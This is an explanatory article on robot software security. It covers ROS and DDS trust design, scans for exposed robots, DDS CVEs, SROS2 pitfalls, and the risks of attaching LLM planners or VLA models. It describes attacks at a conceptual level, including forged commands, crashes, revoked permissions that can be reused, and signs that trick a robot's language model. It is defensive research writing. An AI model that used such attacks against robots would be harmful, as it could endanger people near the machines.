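# Security of Robot Software and of Robots Run by Foundation Models

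## What software runs a robot, and where does a foundation model fit in?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Several programs usually share the computing. One runs the camera, another plans a route, another drives the wheels, and software called middleware carries messages between them. The most widely used open middleware in robotics is the Robot Operating System (ROS), together with its redesigned successor, ROS 2. Despite the name, both run on an ordinary operating system such as Linux.

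Robot security is the study of how people could misuse this software or deceive its sensors, and how to stop them. The subject has grown because engineers now connect foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on very broad data, to the same middleware. A robot with such a model can follow orders in everyday language, but it also responds to far more of what it sees and hears, some of which comes from strangers.

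ROS 2 is under active development. In May 2026 the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* announced the twelfth release of ROS 2, which the team will support until May 2031.

### From the camera to the wheels

A robot that fetches boxes in a hospital stockroom might have a wheeled base, a laser scanner near the floor, a camera on a mast, and a jointed arm with a gripper. If it runs ROS 2, its software consists of nodes, each a program with one job. *ROS core concepts*, a TU Delft course manual, gives two typical jobs: controlling the wheel motors and sending out laser range-finder readings.

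The camera's node reads each image from the hardware and publishes it on a topic, a named channel. Every node that subscribes to that topic receives the image. Engineers call this arrangement publish-subscribe. According to ROS 2's *Topics*, a topic can have any number of publishers and subscribers, and they can come and go while the robot runs. This is convenient for debugging because an engineer can record the camera's images by starting one more subscriber, without disturbing the rest of the system.

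The system is also anonymous, meaning a subscriber does not normally check which node sent a message, although a programmer can make it do so. ROS 2 enforces the type of each field, so text cannot arrive where a number belongs, but it does not automatically check meaning. It accepts a turning speed in degrees per second in a field meant for radians per second, and by default it accepts a well-formed message from a stranger's program as readily as one from the robot's own. ROS 2 hands its messages to an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general communication standard. According to ROS 2's *Release Lyrical Luth*, the default in that release is the package that connects ROS 2 to one such implementation, Fast DDS.

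Topics suit steady streams such as images. For requests, ROS 2 has services and actions. A service handles a quick request and reply. For example, one node can send a request to the arm's driver to check whether the gripper is closed, then wait for the reply. ROS 2's *Services* says programmers should keep these calls short, because the node that sent the request generally does nothing else while it waits. An action is for a job that takes time. ROS 2's *Understanding actions* explains that one node sends a goal, the other returns progress reports and then a result, and the sender can cancel along the way.

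If a nurse selects "gloves" on a tablet, a node looks up where the gloves are and sends that position as an action goal to Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes what happens next. A planner computes a path across a costmap, which is a grid of floor cells marked free, occupied, unknown or near an obstacle. Laser and camera data keep the grid up to date. A controller then follows the path. Many controllers do this by projecting the robot's motion a short way ahead at each update and choosing a feasible movement. The controller outputs a velocity, given in metres per second forward and radians per second of turn.

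A velocity is only a message until software such as ros2_control, which sits between ROS 2 and the hardware, acts on it. ros2_control's *Getting Started* describes a loop with three steps: read the hardware's sensors, update every active controller, and write the new commands back to the hardware. Each controller compares the value it received with the value the sensors measured and corrects for the difference. If a wheel should turn at 5 radians per second and its encoder measures 4.6, the controller raises the command. The motor's electronics turn that command into current, and the wheel speeds up. This conversion of a command into physical movement is called actuation.

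The arm works in much the same way. A motion planner such as MoveIt 2 computes a series of joint positions that brings the gripper to the box, and controllers in ros2_control make the joints follow it. (Roboticists use "controller" for the part of Nav2 that follows a path, for the loop that corrects a motor, and for the separate safety hardware described below. The context usually settles which.)

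Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. A false laser reading adds a nonexistent obstacle to the costmap or removes a real one. A false goal sends the robot to the wrong shelf along a valid path. A false velocity message bypasses the planner and its obstacle data.

### The safety controller

Nav2 includes a node called the Collision Monitor, which makes a last check on the velocity message using sensor data it reads directly, without going through the costmap. It can stop the robot when more than a set number of laser points fall inside a zone around it, slow the robot by a set percentage, or reduce speed so that a collision is always at least a chosen number of seconds away. Checking a 360-point laser scan takes under 5 milliseconds. But the Collision Monitor is ordinary software on an ordinary processor, and Nav2's developers say it has no hard real-time safety certification.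 They offer it partly for robots that lack certified scanners and controllers.

A safety controller is a separate, certified part of the robot that enforces limits and emergency stops regardless of the main software's commands. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer that has sold more than 100,000 robot arms, describes in its *Safety FAQ* (2026) two independent channels that monitor each other so that no single fault can disable a safety function. The system limits the speed of each joint, the speed and force at the tool, and the arm's momentum, and it can keep the arm behind up to eight virtual walls. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety system stops it and cuts power to the motors, either immediately or once the arm is still. TÜV Rheinland, an outside testing body, certified these functions.

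A false message on a topic does not raise these limits, but the limits allow any action that stays within them, including a harmful one such as slowly and gently handing someone the wrong medicine. They also do not cover the whole machine. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the company's safety system does not protect or monitor the tool on the end of the arm.

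The settings matter too, because an installer can configure many of the limits and, where the standards allow it, mute or deactivate some. The 2011 edition of the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, had no cybersecurity requirements. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition requires a security assessment and, where a cyber threat could endanger people, requires the manufacturer to prevent unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data.

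### Two ways to attach a foundation model

In the stockroom as described so far, the nurse can ask only for what a programmer put on the tablet. A foundation model removes that restriction, and where it goes in the chain determines what it can affect. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in such robots, write the chain as a series of functions. Three of them matter here:

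$$p_t = \mathcal{G}(u, o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t), \qquad c_t = \mathcal{K}(a_t, x_t)$$

The planning function $\mathcal{G}$ takes the instruction $u$ and everything observed up to time $t$, and produces a plan $p_t$. The policy $\Pi$ turns the plan and the observations into an action $a_t$. The function $\mathcal{K}$ takes that action and the robot's current state $x_t$, and computes motion commands $c_t$ that the joints can physically carry out. An LLM planner is a language model used as $\mathcal{G}$. A vision-language-action (VLA) model performs the functions of both $\mathcal{G}$ and $\Pi$. The term "embodied foundation model" covers both LLM planners and VLA models.

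With an LLM planner, the nurse can say "two boxes of medium gloves, and whatever we use to clean up iodine". The model receives this request with a description of the robot's skills and often of the scene. It returns a list of steps, such as drive to shelf three, find the box, grasp it, and come back. The list can be plain text, program code, or a fixed format that a program can parse. Other software then translates each step into the matching action goal or joint movement, and Nav2 and the controllers work as before.

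If that translator accepts only a dozen named skills with sensible ranges, the robot can do only what those skills allow, even if the plan is bad. If it instead runs whatever code the model writes, the model can do nearly anything the robot's software can. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that this design makes it natural to inspect a plan before the robot moves, but that the advantage disappears if the rest of the software accepts the plan by default. Researchers have used language models to control the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle common in laboratories, and the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot on general sale. Gong and colleagues cite both as examples.

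A VLA model takes the camera images and the instruction and produces the movements itself. The output may be a set of numbers for the next instant or an "action chunk", a short run of movements that the robot carries out before the model processes new images. There may be no written plan that a supervisor could read to learn why the arm is moving left, or that a filter could search for dangerous sentences. Errors can also build up, because each movement changes the camera images that the model receives next. The outputs still pass through the joint controllers, and through a safety controller if the robot has one.

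OpenVLA, an openly downloadable model from 2024, is a much-studied example. At each step it outputs a small change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand, plus a command for the gripper. A system can also combine the two designs. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, one model reasons about the task and passes steps to a VLA model, which moves the arms.

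Large models often need more computing power than a small robot carries, so the model may run on a distant server. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's technology into four layers: the physical parts, the middleware and drivers, the decision-making software, and the cloud. Network connections join the last two. With a remote model, pictures of the stockroom shelves would leave the building, and instructions for a robot with an arm would come back.

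### Accidents, attacks and who can reach the robot

Engineers traditionally separate safety, which concerns random faults and unintended hazards, from security, which concerns people who mean harm. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and in robotics the two overlap. Feng and colleagues give the example of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An unlucky reflection and an attacker's laser pulse can produce the same false reading and the same collision. But preventing them requires different reasoning. Two redundant channels help against faults because independent parts seldom fail at the same time, whereas an attacker can make both fail together and can keep trying.

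For that reason, security work starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access they have and what they want. For example, a visitor who can walk through a hospital's stockroom, but has no password, might want the robot to drop what it is carrying. The hospital can test whether such a visitor would succeed, whereas "the robot could be hacked" is too vague to test.

A passer-by like that visitor can change what the robot perceives. Liu and colleagues put holding up a sign and shining a light into the camera in separate categories, and the two need different fixes. The camera captures the sign correctly, but the robot wrongly treats the words as an order. Shining a light into the camera makes the image itself false, so the fix has to be better sensing.

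Someone on the robot's network, perhaps using a laptop on badly separated guest Wi-Fi, may be able to reach the middleware and exchange messages with the nodes. A supplier who writes a software package, trains the model or sends out updates can place something in the robot before it arrives at the hospital. A cloud service that hosts the model receives the images and returns the plans, so an intruder who breaks into the service can see the images and change the plans, possibly for every robot that uses it. An authorised user, such as the nurse, may also make a harmful request.

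What an attacker can do depends on their knowledge as well as their position. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe the results. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to compute an input designed to make it fail. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the list of skills. An attack that requires white-box access is much less of a threat to a robot whose model is secret than to one running a model that anyone can download.

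The robot's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input. For the stockroom robot, these include the microphone, the camera's view, the network, the update channel and the link to the cloud. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean the first boundary an attack crosses, and count twelve such surfaces. Under their rule, a robot that swerves because of a sign and one that swerves because of a forged network message were attacked through different surfaces, even if both hit the same shelf.

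Flaws in particular products often have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a public catalogue so that manufacturers, hospitals and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. A robot with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. Many entries also carry a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score from 0 to 10, where 9 and above counts as critical. The base score is higher if an attacker can work over a network without touching the device, if the attack needs no password, and if it does more damage to the secrecy, integrity or availability of a system. The base score does not include bodily injury. CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, added an optional safety rating, but a flaw that corrupts a database and a flaw that makes a robot swing its arm at someone can still have the same base score.

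## Why do robots built on ROS accept commands from strangers?

The designers of ROS deliberately left out security mechanisms because they had no clear model of who might attack a robot and were not security experts, according to *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018). Willow Garage, an American robotics company, introduced the software in 2007, and researchers adopted it widely. It is safe only on a network that strangers can't reach, such as a closed laboratory network. ROS 2 later changed how programs find each other, but it also depends on keeping strangers off the network unless someone switches its protection on.

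### The master in ROS 1

Every ROS 1 system has a central program called the master, which works like a telephone directory. Suppose the stockroom robot runs ROS 1. When its camera node starts, it registers with the master as a publisher of images. A node that needs images gets the camera node's network address from the master, then connects to the camera node and receives the images directly from it. The master also stores parameters, which are settings such as the values that tune an arm's motor control.

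The ROS master trusts any program that connects to it. A stranger who reaches it can list the robot's topics, change its parameters and register a node that publishes velocity messages, which the wheel driver handles like any others. ROS 1 also sends messages unencrypted by default. In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers placed themselves between two nodes and could read and change the messages.

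Protection therefore has to come from outside ROS. A laboratory can block incoming connections with a firewall, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved remote computers join the private network over an encrypted link. The foundation that maintained ROS recommended VPNs, and Willow Garage included one with every PR2, its research robot. But ROS 1 runs the same without a firewall, so a laboratory that leaves its robot open to outside connections gets no warning.

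### Searching the internet for open masters

DeMarinis and colleagues, at Brown University, measured how many ROS masters could be reached from the public internet. Between December 2017 and January 2018 they ran three scans of about 3.7 billion public internet addresses, spreading each scan over seven weekdays to limit the load on other people's networks. They looked for computers that accepted connections on the port (a numbered entry point) that a ROS master uses by default, and kept only those that responded as a ROS master would. They asked each master for the names of its topics, services and parameters. They did not open any camera feed or send any movement command, because a command to an unknown robot could have hurt someone.

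The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 masters, spread over 28 countries. More than 70 per cent were at universities or research institutions. Many had no robot attached. In the first scan, 37 showed signs of a simulator and another 37 were idle. Nineteen had both sensors and actuators, so the team counted them as robots, and 24 had only sensors. Judging by the names, the devices included cameras, drones, a surgical research robot, and an apparatus that moved a dummy fly beside real fruit flies.

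Because the team read only names, it could not confirm what hardware the names referred to. The scans probably also missed some robots, since they could not detect a master on an unusual port or a robot that was off when the scan reached its address. Only 41 hosts appeared in all three scans.

Two of the exposed robots, a drone and a two-armed Baxter, belonged to the research team. The researchers had opened the Baxter's master to the internet for remote experiments and left it open for several months after they finished. When they tested it from outside, their router stopped them from reading its sensors, which protected the privacy of people near the robot. They could still publish joint positions, change the picture on the robot's face, and alter parameters, including the arm controller's settings. Wrong settings could make the arm oscillate and endanger people nearby.

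With permission, the team also tested Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington, which was open to the internet because of an important demonstration. They viewed its camera at 1.5 images per second, read its joint angles, saw a three-dimensional scan of its surroundings and made it play sounds. ROS 1 rejects a request unless both programs have an identical definition of its format, so they could move the robot's neck only after the laboratory gave them its unpublished definition file. The operators said some out-of-range values could have damaged the neck. The format check catches mismatched software, but it does little to stop a stranger when a robot uses standard, public formats, as many do.

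The team contacted the owners of the affected robots and recommended firewalls and VPNs. At the time, the researchers knew of no attacks on ROS robots outside such tests, according to Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*.

These counts are now out of date, as are those by Alias Robotics, a Spanish company founded in 2018 that sells security software and consulting for robots. *aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (Mayoral Vilches, Olalde Mendia and colleagues, 2018) reported one scan that found 56 ROS systems, 11 of which looked like real robots, and another that found 106, 36 of which looked like real robots.

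The newest published count of ROS 1 systems appears to be from September to November 2023, when Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, ran three scans modelled on the Brown ones. They found 194 systems on average, compared with 123 six years earlier. About 57 of these were cleaning robots such as robot vacuums, which did not appear in the Brown results. Without them, the total was close to the old one. The share at research institutions had halved, to about 35 per cent. This matters because the owner of a robot vacuum has probably never heard of ROS or its master.

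Chen and colleagues also tested whether attackers were looking for such robots. In November and December 2023 they ran 38 decoys around the world, each with small ROS 1 and ROS 2 programs that exchanged text. The decoys received over 4,000 packets from more than 220 addresses. Some looked like attacks on other software, but none looked like a malicious search for ROS. This is weak evidence about searches for real robots, since the test was short and the decoys had no cameras or motors to find. Most of the ROS 2 traffic came from Shodan, a public search engine for devices on the internet. In 2018 DeMarinis and colleagues had hoped that Shodan would begin listing ROS masters so that researchers could find and protect open robots, but such a list would be just as useful to attackers.

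### How ROS 2 nodes find each other

ROS 2 has no master and by default uses DDS to connect programs. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Each running process normally has one DDS participant, which represents its nodes on the network. The participant regularly announces its presence by multicast, which sends one message to every listening device on the local network. When two participants find each other, they exchange descriptions of what their nodes publish and subscribe to.

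DDS then matches a publisher with a subscriber if they satisfy three conditions:

- the topic has the same name on both sides
- the type of data is the same
- their delivery settings, such as whether to resend lost messages, are compatible.

By default, DDS connects publishers and subscribers whose topic names, message types and settings match, without checking who they are. If a visitor's laptop joins the hospital network and announces a matching publisher of velocity messages, the wheel driver's subscriber connects to it as it would to the navigation software. The laptop doesn't need a directory to find the robot, because the robot's participants announce themselves. DDS divides traffic into numbered domains to keep separate groups of robots from mixing, but any device on the network can join a domain by using its number.

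The design lets roboticists skip configuring addresses, and it has no central program whose failure would bring down the whole system. Engineers can add authentication, access control and encryption with the SROS2 tools, but these protections are off by default.

Multicast announcements normally stay within the local network, so a stranger sending commands is probably on that network, for example through the guest Wi-Fi. If somebody connects the DDS software directly to the internet, it may also answer messages from far away.

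Since a 2025 release, ROS 2 has given Zenoh, a newer communication system, the same top level of support as DDS. With the default ROS 2 settings, Zenoh programs find each other through a router program instead of announcing themselves by multicast. But Zenoh still matches publishers and subscribers by the name of the data they exchange.

### Thirteen flaws in the DDS software

In the cases so far, the software has worked as designed, but it can also contain mistakes that could let a stranger harm a robot without sending it any valid command. In 2021, researchers from the security companies Trend Micro and TXOne Networks looked for such mistakes together with Alias Robotics and with ADLINK, the main developer of one DDS product. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, by Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, reports on six products: Fast DDS, Cyclone DDS, OpenDDS,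 Connext DDS, CoreDX DDS and GurumDDS.

They concentrated on the code that reads incoming data and found most of the flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The work led to 13 new CVE numbers, with CVSS scores from 6.6 to 8.6, all below the critical range. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory. The table groups the flaws by cause and lists the repairs that Maggi and colleagues reported. It omits the prefix "CVE-2021-" from each number.

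| Cause | Product and CVE number | Access needed | Possible effect | Repair reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled lengths or memory requests in a packet | OpenDDS (38445, 38447) | Network | Crash or exhausted memory | Version 3.18.1 |
| Wrongly calculated buffer size | Connext DDS (38435) | Network | Crash | Version 6.1.0 |
| Wrongly calculated buffer size; heap overflow | GurumDDS (38423, 38439) | Network | Crash, or running the attacker's code | None at publication |
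| Errors in reading configuration files | Connext DDS (38427, 38433); Cyclone DDS (38441, 38443) | A malformed file on the victim's computer | Corrupted memory, possibly running the attacker's code | Connext 6.1.0; Cyclone 0.8.1 |
| Network amplification, which the specification permits | Fast DDS (38425); OpenDDS (38429); Connext DDS (38487); CoreDX DDS (43547) | Network | A flood of unwanted traffic | Partial |

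A buffer is a piece of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. If the buffer is too small for the data, the excess spills into neighbouring memory. Often the program just crashes, but sometimes an attacker can choose data that makes the computer run the attacker's own instructions. For one of the OpenDDS flaws, the published CVE description lists remote code execution as a possible effect, but Maggi and colleagues found that the flaw could only crash the program.

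The configuration-file flaws threaten developers and the companies that assemble robots. DDS products read their settings from text files, so an attacker would have to get a bad file onto one of these victims' computers. This is harder than sending a packet, but one compromised developer can pass a problem on to many customers. The team also found that one DDS developer, which they did not name, had left its software build system open to the internet with a default password. An intruder could have altered the source code. The company never answered the team's messages, but the system was no longer open a few months later.

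Amplification is the hardest problem to fix because it comes from the DDS specification, which all the vendors follow so that their products can work together. According to the CVE descriptions, a specially crafted packet can cause a flood of unwanted traffic that may stop devices from working. Vendors have reduced the effect. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, a ROS forum post by a member of the team, explains that a full fix would mean breaking with the specification, which several vendors will not do because they profit from compatibility.

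Maggi and colleagues write in their introduction that vendors have patched or mitigated the vulnerabilities, but also list the two GurumDDS flaws as unpatched. Google's OSS-Fuzz service now continuously tests the three open-source products (Fast DDS, Cyclone DDS and OpenDDS), which should catch similar mistakes earlier.

To see what a crash would do to a robot, the team used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, with stuffed toys as obstacles. They exploited the Connext DDS flaw over the network. The DDS software crashed and took down a ROS 2 node, so the robot did not detect an obstacle in time to stop. The attacker caused this by stopping messages, without sending a false movement command or altering a sensor reading.

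### How many DDS systems are open to the internet?

The same team sent DDS discovery messages across the public internet for a month and received replies from 643 hosts in 34 countries, belonging to about 100 organisations. China had 333 of the addresses and Finland 118. Universities and research centres were the largest group, at 45 per cent. Nearly 63 per cent of the systems revealed at least one private network address, which helps an intruder map the internal network.

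Not all 643 were robots. DDS is also used in telephone networks, power plants and air traffic control, and the team traced some of the replies to what was probably a Swedish internet provider's broadband equipment. The team also had not shown that all 643 had an unpatched flaw. It identified outdated DDS software at 68 addresses, and called this a lower bound because many systems did not report their version.

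*Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports 708 DDS nodes found in December 2023, some of which monitored or controlled railways. The nodes were at 233 addresses, compared with 643 addresses in the earlier count.

The two scans do not show whether exposure rose or fell. The later count was almost two thirds lower, but the teams sent different messages, and DDS products do not all answer the same ones. The forum post describes a message that Cyclone DDS answered and Fast DDS did not. Fast DDS accounted for 426 of the addresses in the earlier scan, while OpenSplice, an older product, was the most common in the later one. The later scan may therefore have missed most Fast DDS systems.

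### Alias Robotics and Open Robotics

Alias Robotics announced the 13 flaws in a press release, and Open Robotics, the non-profit that maintained ROS, objected. The trade publication Robotics 24/7 reported both sides. Alias warned of "devastating consequences" and counted more than 650 vulnerable devices worldwide, naming NASA, Huawei and Siemens among the owners of affected robots. Open Robotics answered that vendors had dealt with most or all of the problems and that nobody had documented an attack using them. Its developer advocate, Katherine Scott, said, "we frankly do not understand the reason to issue a press release". She argued that the flaws were in individual vendors' products, not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS specification, and that a useful announcement would have told people how to update.

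Victor Mayoral Vilches, a co-founder of Alias, replied that the company could still exploit several flaws in the development version of ROS 2, that some of the proposed fixes did not work, and that Open Robotics had never contacted Alias about the findings.

Open Robotics had a good point about how many robots the flaws affected. ROS 2 does not support OpenDDS, and few people use GurumDDS with it. Maggi and colleagues marked ROS 2 as affected by all 13 flaws because DDS is its default middleware, but a robot running Cyclone DDS is not exposed to a buffer error in GurumDDS. Alias also spoke of affected robots at NASA and Siemens, whereas the joint study describes those organisations only as users of DDS for launch control and wind power.

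Scott's argument about the specification was weaker. Four vendors' products had the amplification flaw because they all followed the specification, which still needs to change. One of those products was Fast DDS, the default in the current ROS 2 release.

Alias Robotics also had a commercial interest in the findings. *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS) for ROS 2* presents them and ends by recommending the company's Robot Immune System, a security product for robots. This is a reason to be careful with the company's description of the danger, but not to dismiss the flaws themselves. One of the main developers of Cyclone DDS co-authored the study, and several vendors issued patches. Mayoral Vilches was also already familiar with ROS 2. In the preface to the doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches recalls joining the group that started ROS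 2 in 2014.

Even repairing all 13 flaws would not keep strangers out of a ROS 2 network whose security features are off.

### After the end of ROS 1

Open Robotics' *ROS Noetic End-of-Life* set 31 May 2025 as the end of support for Noetic, the last version of ROS 1. The ROS project made its ROS 1 code repository read-only that day. The robot maker PAL Robotics followed, ending its official support for ROS 1 systems on 31 March 2026, according to its *Moving forward together*.

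Most new work now uses ROS 2. Its share of ROS package downloads rose from 72 per cent in October 2024 to 91.2 per cent a year later, according to Open Robotics' *2024 ROS Metrics Report* and *2025 ROS Metrics Report*. The share rose because ROS 2 downloads nearly quadrupled, not because people abandoned ROS 1 in large numbers. Monthly ROS 1 downloads fell only from 12.2 million to 11.6 million, about 5 per cent, over a year that included the end of support.

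Downloads are also a poor guide to which robots are running. An automated build system can download the same packages every night, while a vacuum cleaner shipped with ROS 1 may never download anything from Open Robotics. The 2023 scans predate the end of support, so they cannot show whether owners have since replaced or disconnected their ROS 1 robots. Owners who have not are still running a master that trusts every connection, and the project no longer fixes new flaws in it.

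## How much does ROS 2's security layer protect?

When SROS2's protections are on, a visitor's laptop on the hospital network can still announce that it publishes velocity messages, but the robot's nodes ignore the laptop because it cannot prove that it belongs to the system. Many robots run without SROS2, and it protects much less against an attacker who already controls a robot or a program on one.

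### Certificates, permissions and encryption

SROS2 does not encrypt anything itself. It prepares files, and the DDS software reads them and applies a standard called DDS Security.

The system relies on key pairs, each made up of a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone can have. A program signs data with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A certificate is a file that ties a public key to a name, and a certificate authority signs the file to vouch for that link. In the stockroom, the hospital's robotics team would act as the authority and sign certificates for the camera driver, the navigation software and the rest.

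Each certificate belongs to an enclave, which is a process or group of processes that share one identity and one set of permissions. According to ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security*, an enclave needs six files:

| File | Purpose | Shared by all enclaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Proves the enclave's identity | No |
| Certificate | Ties the enclave's name to its public key | No |
| Permissions file | Lists what the enclave may publish and subscribe to | No |
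| Governance file | Sets rules for the whole domain | Yes |
| Identity authority's certificate | Lets nodes check each other's certificates | Yes |
| Permissions authority's certificate | Lets nodes check the permissions and governance files | Yes |

The wheel driver's permissions file would let it subscribe to velocity messages and publish how far the wheels have turned. The camera driver's file would let it publish images but leave out the velocity topic, so an intruder who took over the camera driver could not use its permissions to steer. The governance file sets rules such as whether programs without a certificate may join and which traffic DDS must encrypt. The permissions authority, often the same one that issues certificates, signs both files, so nobody can edit them unnoticed. In an exercise in the ROS 2 tutorial *Understanding the security keystore*, adding a single space to a signed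 permissions file stops the node from starting.

*DDS Security in ROS2* (2018), a set of slides from RTI, the company that sells Connext DDS, describes the order of the checks. The DDS software first checks that a program's own files allow it to join and to create its publishers and subscribers. When two participants discover each other, each makes the other prove that it holds the private key for its certificate, and each learns the other's permissions. They agree on a shared secret by the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties compute the same secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper. Each publisher uses that secret to send its subscribers the key for its messages. A participant ignores any other participant that fails a check.

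DDS can encrypt traffic, which hides the content and reveals any alteration, or sign it, which reveals alteration but leaves the content readable. *SROS2* (2022), by Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, prints part of the governance file that the tools generated at the time. Its settings refuse programs without a certificate and encrypt message contents and discovery data, but only sign the outer packets that carry them.

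### Two settings decide whether any of this applies

The files have no effect until someone turns on a master switch, which is off by default. A second setting determines what happens when a node's files are missing or faulty. By default, the node starts anyway, without protection (permissive mode). If the setting is "Enforce", the node does not start. Both settings are case sensitive, and in the Humble release any other value of the second setting counts as permissive, according to Nav2's *ROS 2 rclcpp + rcl*. Typing "enforce" in lower case therefore selects permissive mode.

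The permissive mode can hide a serious mistake. If one node has faulty security files, it starts unprotected and cannot communicate with the protected nodes, so an engineer will probably notice the problem. If every node has the same fault, they all start unprotected and can communicate with each other. The robot then works normally, but an outsider can join its ROS 2 network without authenticating.

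### When one robot in the fleet is hostile

Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), tested SROS2 against a stronger attacker than the visitor with a laptop. They assumed a fleet under a central control station, with SROS2 on and correctly configured, and an attacker who fully controls one of the robots. The attacker could have gained control through a software bug or a malicious package that a developer downloaded, or a cloud service that coordinates robots from several organisations might have let in a dishonest one. The attacker can read every file on the robot and record nearby wireless traffic, but cannot forge certificates or break the encryption. They examined whether the robot can get access that the owner has not granted or has withdrawn.

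The team searched for flaws with a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified system can reach and reports any that break a given rule. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so the researchers simplified it first. They turned the communication code into a graph with 1,283 points, removed the parts that only validate a programmer's input, and picked 23 key functions from the 89 points that remained. They then used CSP#, a language for modelling processes that run at the same time, to describe how the functions interact. The model contains the system owner, the nodes, and the DDS participants that send and receive for the nodes.

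The rules came from ROS 2's official threat model. The researchers wrote six of them in temporal logic, which can express that something must hold at every moment. One reads:

$$\Box \bigwedge_{i,j} \left( pub_{ij} = ppub_{ij} \right)$$

Here $pub_{ij}$ is 1 if the owner currently allows node $i$ to publish on topic $j$, and $ppub_{ij}$ is 1 if the node's DDS participant can actually do so. The symbol $\Box$ means "always". The rule requires a node's actual permissions to always match those set by the owner, even just after the owner changes them.

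The team ran the checker, called PAT, on a ROS 2 sample project with two nodes and two topics. They designed the method to report only violations that the system can reach, but it can miss flaws. It does not check for coding errors such as the buffer mistakes in DDS products. It also missed a leak that the researchers found manually, in which the size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal which nodes communicate.

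They described four flaws, all present in Eloquent, Foxy and Galactic, the three ROS 2 releases they examined.

When an owner reduces a robot's permissions, SROS2 installs a new signed file but does not cancel the old one. The old signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the robot can present the old file and regain any access the robot once had. To prevent this, the owner has to revoke the old credentials so that other robots refuse them.

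DDS reads a node's permissions only when its participant starts, so a hostile robot can keep the permissions it started with by not restarting its node, even without an old file. The owner could make every participant leave and rejoin after each permissions change, but this would interrupt the robots' work.

The default settings also leak information about the system's structure to a robot that only listens. Deng and colleagues link this to two earlier CVE entries. According to *CVE-2019-19627* in the US National Vulnerability Database, SROS2 version 0.8.1 leaks information about nodes however the owner sets packet protection. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a medium CVSS score of 5.3. The ROS community wrote patches, but in 2022 the main version of ROS 2 did not include them.

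Finally, many permissions files contain unnecessary information. The files are signed but not encrypted, and the researchers found that most of those in official ROS 2 projects included details of other nodes' access and security settings, which an attacker who controls one robot can read. Owners can fix this themselves by giving each robot a file that covers only its own work.

### What the hostile robot could do

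The team tested the first three flaws in simulation, using fleet-coordination software from Open Robotics. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its permissions for each area after finishing there. It eventually had access to the automatic doors in every area and closed them on other robots. On a simulated campus, a robot sent false positions in a delivery robot's name. The control station planned a route from the wrong starting point, and the delivery robot followed it into obstacles. In a simulated clinic, the hostile robot only listened, but it could locate the other robots every minute and infer which one was delivering items and which was guiding people to the waiting area.

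Deng and colleagues repeated the attacks with three TurtleBot3 robots in a model of an Amazon warehouse. With local obstacle avoidance off, the victim crashed into walls and other robots. With it on, the victim didn't crash but stopped working, because its obstacle avoidance contradicted the route from the control station. The researchers give no success rates, so the tests show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

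### A defence that moves the decision to honest robots

In SROS2, each robot gives the others a signed file listing its own permissions. Deng and colleagues proposed a system in which supplying an out-of-date file would not help an attacker, because honest robots would hold lists of who may send and receive each kind of message. The system uses private broadcast encryption, which lets a sender encrypt one message so that only chosen recipients can read it, without revealing who they are.

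Each recipient $i$ has an ordinary public key $pk_i$, a secret number $\alpha_i$, and a published value $g^{\alpha_i}$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a mathematical group. To send a message, the publisher picks a random message key $K$ and a random number $t$, and computes $W = g^t$. For each permitted recipient it then prepares an entry:

$$c_i = H\!\left(g^{t\alpha_i}\right) \,\|\, \mathrm{Enc}_{pk_i}\!\left(vk \,\|\, g^{t\alpha_i} \,\|\, K\right)$$

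$H$ is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint. $vk$ is the key for checking the publisher's signature, and $\|$ joins pieces of data. The publisher encrypts the message once with $K$, signs the whole package and broadcasts it.

A robot that receives the package raises $W$ to the power of its own secret number, hashes the result and looks for an entry that begins with that hash. If there is none, the message is for someone else and the robot can stop. If there is one, the robot decrypts it to get $K$ and checks the signature. It accepts the message only if $vk$ is on the owner's list of permitted publishers. A hostile robot with an old permissions file is no longer on the honest robots' lists, so it can't read their messages or get them to accept its own.

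The researchers checked the design with two formal verification tools and repeated the physical attacks, none of which worked. But the owner still has to deliver new lists to the honest robots, and a robot that misses an update will keep treating the attacker as permitted. The defence also does not stop a hostile robot from flooding the network.

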